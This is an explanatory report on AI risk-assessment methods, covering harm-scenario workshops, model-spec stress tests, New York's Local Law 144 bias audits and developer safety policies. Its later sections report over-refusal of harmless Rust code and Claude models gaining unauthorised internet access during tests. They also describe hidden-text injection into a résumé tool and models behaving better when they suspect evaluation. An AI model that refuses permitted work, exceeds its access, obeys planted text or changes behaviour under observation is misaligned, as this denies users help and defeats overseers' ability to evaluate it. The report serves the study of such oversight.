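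The result is encouraging but uncertain. Seven kinds of harm came up only in the discussion group, and three of those rest on a single answer. The discussion group also spent longer on the study. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, and most participants had technical backgrounds, so they may have overlooked what would worry patients. The study reports t-statistics in the hundreds, apparently because its tests treated computer-generated resamples as extra data, so they are little help in judging how reliable a difference among 45 people is.

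Zhao and colleagues also ran the study on 150 simulated participants, which were language models told to answer as people of a given age, sex, ethnicity and education. Stories and discussion again increased the variety, with entropy rising from 1.84 to 2.21 after the stories and 3.16 after the discussion. This is evidence about how language models respond to stories and shouldn't count as a larger sample of people. The simulated participants never mentioned economic loss, political harm or violence, all of which the human discussion group raised. After the discussion, 17.6% of their answers concerned cultural harms, compared with 2.9% of the human group's.

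### How far the ratings can be trusted

Listing harms is easier than agreeing on which ones matter. Wang and colleagues recruited seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, to assess the 989 harms their participants had listed. Three raters judged each harm's likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

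One participant had suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3, and its severity as 1, 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave higher scores may have known more about how journalists use such tools. If so, averaging the scores would have hidden the most useful information.

Disagreement this large could reorder a table of priorities. If three people rate how often managers will use the scores for dismissals as 1, 3 and 6, and the other ratings stay the same, the scenario's priority is 81, 243 or 486, which could place it last or first. The company should ask the people who gave the highest and lowest ratings for their reasons before averaging them. It should also hesitate to drop a severe scenario just because most participants find it implausible. Some banks dropped severe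 scenarios for that reason before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can suggest uses that a team would not have considered. Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use a program that detects toxic text to screen job applicants. This usually surprised participants, and one reasoned that such screening could wrongly reject people from under-represented groups and damage the company's efforts to recruit them. Other suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths-tutoring program to explain investment schemes. Some participants found even these useful, and a person can delete a bad idea in seconds.

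Models also leave out some kinds of harm. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), Allaham and Diakopoulos gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles. They asked for one negative impact of each and compared the answers with the impacts in the articles. They also tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, after training it on such articles.

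| Kind of impact | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economic | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Governance, such as a lack of accountability | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content, such as fake images | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

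GPT-4 often named job losses and privacy, but almost never governance. The gaps in the last two rows are less certain because they are based on about ten and six news items. A model asked for only one impact is more likely to give the most obvious answer, so asking for 20 might have filled some of the gaps. Training on the news made the small model's answers more varied, but 9% of them weren't negative impacts. News coverage is an imperfect standard because editors choose which harms to report.

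Newer models may have different gaps, so a company that uses one to suggest scenarios should compare them with a list from another source, such as past incidents. The company should also check what the model refuses to write, because safeguards can keep the most dangerous scenarios off the list.

### A search through 300,000 conflicts of values

Researchers can run scenarios written by one language model on other models and observe what happens. In October 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, to look for problems in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. For example, a specification may require a model to follow instructions and to look after the user's interests, but include no rule for when the two conflict.

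The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote a request for each pair that made it hard to satisfy both values, plus two versions in which the user leaned towards one of them. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Removing refusals and incomplete requests left over 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers identified 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

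They put the scenarios to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement on that scenario. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if half the models score 1 and the other half 4. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

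Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's specification to see whether disagreement pointed to problems in it. Three models acted as judges, and an answer failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row in the table comes from a sample of 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
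| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The study's headline result, that violations were 5 to 13 times as common where models disagreed, counts only scenarios in which all five models failed. The lower figure compares rates of 5.1% and 1.1%. The higher one compares the scenarios with the most disagreement, in which all five failed 9.7% of the time, to those with the least, in which the rate was 0.7%.

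As expected, at least one model fails more often when the answers vary. The last column is more interesting because if five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, perhaps no answer could have satisfied the rules. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in the rules when they read individual cases. OpenAI's specification told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request had both a legitimate and a harmful use, a model could therefore break the specification whether it answered or refused.

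The figures alone don't prove that the specification is at fault, because hard questions could cause both disagreement and mistakes. The judges were also inconsistent, with any two of them agreeing on about 70% of answers. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, but that would have risen to 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough for a failure. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting list of other topics because it contained nothing false, and another objected that the omissions made it inaccurate.

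Disagreement also helped the researchers find models that behaved unlike the rest. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. Some larger models refused to write Rust code that used "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language, although smaller models correctly identified the request as harmless.

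### Errors that all the models share

A search limited to scenarios where models strongly disagree will miss cases where they all give the same wrong answer. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the specification, which required models to present views from across the range of opinion. Some readers will think the models were right and the specification was wrong, but there was a conflict to resolve either way.

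Such cases may be numerous even if their rate is low. All five models failed in only 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement. But if those scenarios were 14 times as common as the ones with the most disagreement, they would contain about as many shared failures. The count also leaves out any error that the judges shared. The judges were language models too, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was among the five models being tested.

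The résumé company could use this method by giving 500 résumés to three different models and reading the ones on which the models' scores differ most. It might discover that its instructions don't make clear whether unpaid care work counts as experience. But if all three models marked down applicants with career gaps, their scores would agree and the company would miss the error. To find it, testers could compare each résumé's scores with and without a career gap.

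Zhang and colleagues' search also under-represents real biological and chemical dangers, because the models that wrote the scenarios refused many requests involving high risks.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to writing scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then build on these scenarios to model how each risk could lead to harm.

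The code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, which leaves much to the signatory's judgement. One company could write three broad scenarios for cyberattacks and another 50 detailed ones, and both could argue that they had complied. An auditor would have to assess whether the scenarios were good enough, since counting them would reveal little. The commitment also applies only to developers of the most capable models, so it would not require the résumé company to write any scenarios about its managers.

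### Imagined harms and recorded ones

One way to check how well people foresee harms is to compare the harms they predict with harms that have happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers describe in their model documentation, the risks that researchers describe, and the harms in a database of AI incidents.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
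|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers gave malicious use less than a fifth of the weight it has in the incident records. Some may have left it out because they expected the companies that use their models to deal with it. The figures for overreliance are harder to interpret, because researchers may worry about it too much, or it may rarely reach the database since people who slowly lose a skill don't make the news. A company that took its scenarios only from past incidents would miss uses nobody has tried yet, and would probably miss gradual harms like overreliance too.

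### What a longer session would not find

Careful participants can list most of the résumé assistant's flaws as possibilities, but they can't find out which are real. They may suspect that hidden text would fool the model (a) or that scans would cause trouble (b), but someone would have to upload such files to find out. They could imagine an ordinary résumé getting an absurd score (e), but they couldn't tell whether this happens once in 50 résumés or once in 50,000. They could ask what would follow if the yearly bias audit lapsed (d) without learning that it has lapsed. They might also wonder whether the assistant behaves differently when it is being tested (f), but discussion couldn't settle that.

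Dramatic scenarios can also take up most of a session. Participants may spend an hour on an applicant who tricks the assistant and a minute on a missed audit date, because the trick makes a better story. The healthcare study hints at the same danger. None of its simulated participants' answers included cultural harms before a discussion that raised cultural bias, and more than a sixth did afterwards. Organisers can reduce the problem by having people write their own lists before anyone tells a story, and by setting aside time for routine failures.

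Harms to people who are absent are harder to deal with. One Farsight participant realised they had been thinking from a very American point of view and had not considered that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones. The résumé company could invite an employee representative, who would have good reason to ask about dismissals. But it would do so only if someone had already realised that a hiring tool could affect current employees.

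## What does a compliance audit find, and what does it miss?

Compliance auditors find broken rules, including rules about records and deadlines that no test of a system's behaviour could check. They miss harms that no rule covers, and they can pass an organisation that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

### From a requirement to a finding

Auditors start by turning each requirement into a criterion that two people would probably judge the same way. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague, but "get a bias audit every year" is easier to check because the report is dated. The auditors then gather evidence, record each unmet criterion, and agree on a fix and a deadline with the managers responsible. Later they check whether the fix works.

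Suppose the résumé company hires in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. The company's own policy also requires it to log every score. Its internal auditors might record the following:

| Requirement | Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly bias audit (law) | A bias audit less than a year old on every day of use | The latest report and the supplier's invoices | Departure: the report is 19 months old, and the company used the assistant yesterday |
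| Notice to applicants (law) | Each job advert mentions the tool | 30 adverts chosen at random | Met in all 30 |
| Logging (company policy) | A record of the résumé, score and model version for each decision | 25 recent applications chosen at random | Departure: the engineers can't produce any records |

The two departures make up flaw (d). No test of the assistant could have revealed them, because its scores don't change when its bias audit expires. Every advert in the sample carried the notice, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of all the adverts could still lack it.

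The missing logs also make the lapsed bias audit harder to fix. A bias auditor would normally analyse the assistant's past scores, but the company has none. The law then allows "test data", which can mean invented applicants. The company could comply again within weeks without learning how its real applicants had fared. If internal auditors check only the date on the new report, they will close the finding too early. They should keep it open until logging works and a bias auditor has analysed real scores.

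### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's law is the best-documented case of compulsory AI audits. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, and it requires independent bias audits of tools that score or select people for hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) rules out auditors who work for the employer or the tool's supplier, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. An employer's internal auditors can therefore check that a proper bias audit took place, but they can't perform one.

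The bias auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio doesn't account for chance. With only 100 people in each group, a tool that treated men and women identically would produce a gap of ten or more people about 18% of the time.

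Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the results but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies once it has published that figure and told applicants about the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, including a city law that a different city agency enforces.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The bias auditor has to report how many applicants this applies to, but leaves them out of the ratios and may not guess their sex or race from other information.

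Suppose the tool in the example also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8. If all 20 are women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, or 33%, and the actual ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.5 = 0.67. If all 20 are men, it selected 50 of 120 men, or 42%, and the actual ratio is 0.96.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the bias audits that employers and suppliers had published by November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, more applicants had missing information than complete information. Where the number of applicants with missing information was available, the researchers calculated how low each group's impact ratio could be if all those applicants belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them. On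 this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Bias auditors could narrow the range further by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. Employers usually have this information, but the law doesn't require them to publish it.

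### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

The résumé assistant gives scores instead of selecting people. For such tools, the bias auditor finds the median score of all the applicants and treats everyone above it as selected. This can hide a large difference among the highest scores. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 18 | 2 |
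| 60–79 | 32 | 48 |
| Below 60 | 50 | 50 |

The median score is about 60. Half of the men and half of the women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1. But if recruiters interview only people who score at least 80, they interview 18% of the men and 2% of the women, and the ratio is 0.11.

Real data can show a similar problem. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, using data on about 77,000 candidates. The company selected people who scored at least 50 out of 100. Each model was checked for differences by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off, but the median rule detected no problem. Three is a modest number, partly because a cut-off of 50 is often close to the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could get a much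 more misleading result from the median rule.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off. This is useful if the auditor doesn't know which cut-offs employers use. If a company's cut-off is known, calculating the ratio at that cut-off is simpler and more informative for the company.

### What employers published

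Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for bias audits on the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have published an audit where the students didn't find it. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. *Null Compliance* uses the phrase in its title to mean that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that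 don't.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The published audits may therefore show better results than audits overall. Gerchick and colleagues cite an early count in which 96% of 386 impact ratios, drawn from 13 reports, were above 0.8. In their own larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because each report contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread across most reports.

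Readers can learn very little about the tool from some of the published audits. Of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% relied on test data. In some cases the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough scores, random data produces similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

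Reports based on real applicants had problems too. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Employers set different cut-offs, and the combined figures could hide one employer's bias. One auditor also declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

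### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality and data of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, and how employers had published the results, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

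The Comptroller published the findings in December 2025 and blamed the difference partly on the city's procedures. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department had already told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no extra resources for the new law, and was taking an "education-first" approach.

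The count of 17 is also uncertain, because these were potential violations that the city declined to investigate fully. All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so neither review covered employers that should have published one and hadn't.

The city mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in two years. The low number isn't reassuring, because applicants may not have known that a tool had scored them or where to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's argument that it had no evidence of widespread violations isn't very convincing, given how little it had done to look for them.

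Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the department in early 2026, and the city has expanded its staff. In May, Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, gave the council a long list of recent cases, including a $5 million recovery from delivery apps, but none was under Local Law 144. The list was a selection of successes, so such cases may still exist. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory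 their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Developers and their own safety policies

Some AI developers write safety policies for themselves, and auditors can check those in the same way as a law. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy commits the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to strengthening its safeguards if they reach certain thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four departures or possible departures:

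- It completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing models' ability to act on their own, without first changing the policy. Anthropic considered the policy ambiguous on this point.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
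- The evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is plausible for the late evaluations, because three extra days would rarely matter and the company says the time improved the tests. The incomplete evaluations are more worrying, because a dangerous-ability test is meant to measure what a model can do at its best, and a test that leaves out standard techniques may underestimate it. A compliance auditor could spot the missed deadline by checking dates, but would need to know how to test a language model to find the missing techniques.

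Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The late evaluations would have been finished ahead of the new deadline. This may be a good reason for the change, but a company that writes its own rules can also resolve a departure from a rule by changing the rule. An auditor should judge each action against the version in force at the time, and separately ask whether later changes weakened the policy.

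That takes some care, because Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. It publishes the old versions and, for most revisions, a marked-up copy, so outsiders can follow the changes. The 2026 revisions also changed the arrangements for outside reviews and internal reporting channels.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can also ask an outside body to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any failures to meet the requirements. Certification normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

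A certificate is evidence that these arrangements exist and that people followed them in the sample the certifiers examined, but not that any particular model is accurate, fair or hard to attack. The organisation also decides much of what the certifiers check, because it chooses which activities the certificate covers and how much risk to accept. Two certified companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about releasing the same product.

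The résumé company could earn a certificate while its assistant followed instructions in hidden text (a) and misread scans (b). Certification might still help with the lapsed bias audit (d), because a company that has to schedule audits and correct what they find is more likely to notice the lapse. Even then, the certifiers might sample other systems and miss the lapse themselves.

### Legal duties for hiring tools at the end of 2026

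Newer US laws on AI in hiring mostly require employers to tell people about a tool, without requiring a bias audit. The table summarises the legal position that Cunningham and Witt (2026) described in August in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

| Place | Status | Yearly bias audit | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | In force | Required | Publish a summary and notify applicants |
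| Illinois | In force since January 2026, but the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices | Not required | Tell people about the use of AI, and don't use AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut | Takes effect in October 2027 | Not required | Give written notice of the tool, its purpose and the personal data it uses |

An auditor in Illinois could easily check whether an employer had sent its notices. The ban on discriminatory effects is harder to check, because an employer that never measures how different groups fare can't know whether it complies. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to test for such effects even where no law requires an audit. Courts in Connecticut may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers there another reason to test.

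### Harms that no rule names

Legislators choose which uses of AI to regulate before anyone knows where all the harms will occur. Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, and the European Union's AI Act singles out high-risk uses such as education and employment. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for bias in the rest of daily life.

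The researchers took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a choice between two reasonable actions for each. One choice was whether to reserve a childcare place through an online portal or by texting the provider. The model then made each choice while playing characters of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group. They kept a case if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would easily explain.

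The final set of 506 cases covered all 17 areas of life in the survey. In one case, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Across 20 cases, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as apps and forms 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An AI assistant that acted on this pattern might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, which would leave its user with less evidence in a later dispute. An employer, shop or software company could comply with every rule on hiring tools without ever checking for this pattern.

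The study doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it. If a scenario produced no significant difference, the model could rewrite it up to three times. With four attempts each, about 150 of the 804 combinations tested could have shown a significant difference by chance, even with no real bias. The researchers found far more than that, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max mostly ranked the groups in the same order on the 306 cases that were repeated. But these models played the same characters in the same scenarios, so some of the stereotypes may have come from how a model had written that material. Real assistants also seldom get explicit instructions to play a member of a group.

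Extending the law to more areas of life would be a clumsy remedy. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people to choose which case in each pair more urgently needed a review. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in the cases' priority, so a law that added "shopping" to its list would cover many trivial cases along with the worrying ones. The participants' judgments were also unreliable, because they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance and some dismissed a bias that matched a stereotype they believed.

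### Systems and uses outside the scope

The résumé company might argue that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to its assistant because recruiters read the résumés and decide for themselves. But recruiters usually start with the highest scores, and if they stop once they have filled ten interviews, the score determines whose résumés they read. The city counts screening as an employment decision, though the company could still dispute how much weight the score carries. An internal auditor should ask who decided that a system was out of scope, then watch recruiters at work to check the reasoning.

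An audit can also cover one use of a system but not another. Local Law 144 covers the use of scores to assess applicants for a specific job and employees up for promotion, but not their use by managers to choose whom to dismiss (c). A bias auditor could follow the law and never learn that managers use the scores this way. Internal auditors would be more likely to discover it if a scenario session had already led the company to forbid this use and log who requested each score.

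### Yearly audits and monthly updates

If the résumé assistant's supplier updates the model every month, a bias audit of January's version provides little information about the version recruiters use in November. Local Law 144 allows employers to rely on an audit for a year, even if the tool changes in the meantime. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports didn't identify the version.

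Some employers don't even keep to the yearly schedule. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

A company could instead require a new check after every significant update. It would then have to define "significant", and managers in a hurry would be tempted to define it narrowly. A workable compromise is to run a small, fixed set of checks after every update, and run the full audit only once a year or when there are major changes.

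### The case for fixed criteria

Defenders of compliance audits can reply that fixed criteria make organisations easier to compare and hold to account than more open-ended practices do. Two red teams may find different weaknesses and both have done good work. But the city and the Comptroller checked 32 companies' audits against the same requirements, so when the city found one problem and the Comptroller found at least 17, the gap was evidence that someone had made mistakes. Anthropic's evaluations could count as three days late only because the company had committed to a deadline.

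Publishing comparable results can also change how companies behave. Alexander and colleagues cite commercial face-analysis systems, which suppliers improved after researchers publicly named the ones that worked less well for some groups. This shows why a common measure is useful, although the research was not a compliance audit.

The results of New York's audits are less comparable than they appear. An impact ratio by definition cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a higher one, mostly because auditors had used different groups as the baseline. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city collect all the audits in one public place, keep old ones, require version numbers and a standard format, and make employers register an audit before they use a tool. These changes would make the audits easier to compare and violations easier to spot.

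Standardisation wouldn't correct a badly chosen measure. If every employer applied the median rule correctly, the results would be comparable but might still not show who gets the highest scores. The résumé company can keep the official figure for comparison with other employers and add the impact ratio at the score its recruiters use.

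## Does using all four practices close the gaps?

A company that used all four practices would probably find four of the résumé assistant's six flaws. It would probably miss the rare absurd scores (e) and the assistant's tendency to behave better when tested (f), and (f) could distort every behavioural test the company ran.

### Six flaws against four practices

In the table, "likely" means competent people following the practice as designed would probably find the flaw. "By luck" means they would need something the practice doesn't guarantee, such as a participant who happens to know a certain trick. A flaw counts as found once someone has described it precisely enough for a colleague to check.

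| Flaw | Red-teaming | Stress test | Scenario analysis | Compliance audit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden text raises scores | Likely | Not found | By luck | Not found | Attackers look for such tricks, but a scenario group needs a member who has heard of this one. |
| (b) Scores collapse on scans and long résumés | By luck | Likely | By luck | Not found | Scans and extra pages are obvious stressors, but a red team has little reason to try them. |
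| (c) Managers use scores for dismissals | Not found | By luck | Likely | By luck | The assistant works normally, so someone has to ask who else might want a score. |
| (d) The bias audit has lapsed and there are no logs | By luck | Not found | Not found | Likely | Auditors check dates and records, while a red team might only notice that nobody logged its attacks. |
| (e) One ordinary résumé in 50,000 gets an absurd score | By luck | By luck | Not found | Not found | A test of 3,000 ordinary résumés has a 6% chance of including such a case. |
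| (f) The assistant behaves better under test | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Testers see only the better behaviour, and the company has no logs of ordinary use to compare it with. |

The table makes the combination look more effective than it is, because each of the first four flaws suits one practice. Real flaws match the practices less neatly, and some would be marked "by luck" in every column.

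Practices can also find more together than separately. Once a scenario session has led the company to forbid using the scores for dismissals (c), compliance auditors have a rule to check. Repairing the logs (d) also helps with the absurd scores (e), because the company could then compare a whole year's scores with a second model's and have people read the résumés where the two differ most. None of the four practices includes this comparison, but it depends on logs the company probably wouldn't have kept without a compliance audit.

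### Independent and coinciding misses

Suppose two practices each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 30% get past both, because the second practice finds nothing that the first missed.

Two teams can work separately and still miss many of the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Say that each practice misses 5% of the easy flaws and 55% of the hard ones, and that half of all flaws are hard. Each practice still misses 30% overall. But the share that both miss is (0.05² + 0.55²) ÷ 2, or about 15%. When two practices find the same flaws hard, the general formula is

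share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across flaws

The variance is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Using four such practices instead of two would leave 4.6% of flaws undetected, compared with 0.8% if their misses were fully independent.

Two practices together catch more flaws than they would if their misses were independent, as long as the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other. Each flaw then has a 5% chance of being missed by one practice and a 55% chance of being missed by the other, so both miss only about 3% of flaws (0.05 × 0.55).

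| How the two practices' misses are related | Share of flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same flaws | 30% |
| They find the same flaws hard | 15% |
| Their misses are independent | 9% |
| Flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other | 3% |

A company that already has a red team will therefore usually gain more from a first stress test than from a second red team of the same kind. But it can lose much of that gain if it organises the practices badly.

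Different practices can miss the same problem if the same staff carry them out. Suppose three engineers run the red team, choose the stressors and attend the scenario session. If none of them has ever applied for a job with a paper résumé, they may forget about scanned résumés in all three.

The four practices can also share a gap if they all work from a single list of harms, because any harm the first group leaves off is then missing from every later test. A single list does save effort, and in the framework by Raji and colleagues, the ranked list of failures is meant to guide the testing. The red team could work without seeing the list for its first few days, then compare its ideas with the scenario group's.

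Practices that use the same test environment are all exposed to its faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner had built all four tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. More tests in that environment would have had the same fault, even with different tasks.

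Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but because Claude did the reviewing, the search could still have missed any kind of incident that Claude tends to excuse.

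### Testing a version that people do not use

A test environment can also differ from the product. Before the US elections of November 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting, and NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

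Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use this interface to connect their own software to the model, and it can lack features the website has. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web version.

If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's objection was still reasonable to raise, since a voter is more likely to use the website. Testers can settle such disputes by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and publishing both error rates.

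The mistake can make a system look better or worse than it is. For convenience, the résumé company's engineers might run every test through the developer interface, pasting in text instead of uploading files. The company would then get three clean results for the same reason. The red team could miss half of flaw (a), the stress testers would never see a scan fail (flaw (b)), and a bias audit on invented applicants would measure a version of the product that nobody uses.

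### How often models suspect a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then red-teaming, stress testing and bias audits that use invented applicants would all overstate how well it behaves. This problem, called evaluation awareness, affects all behavioural tests, so adding more of them doesn't remove it.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines some models before release. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

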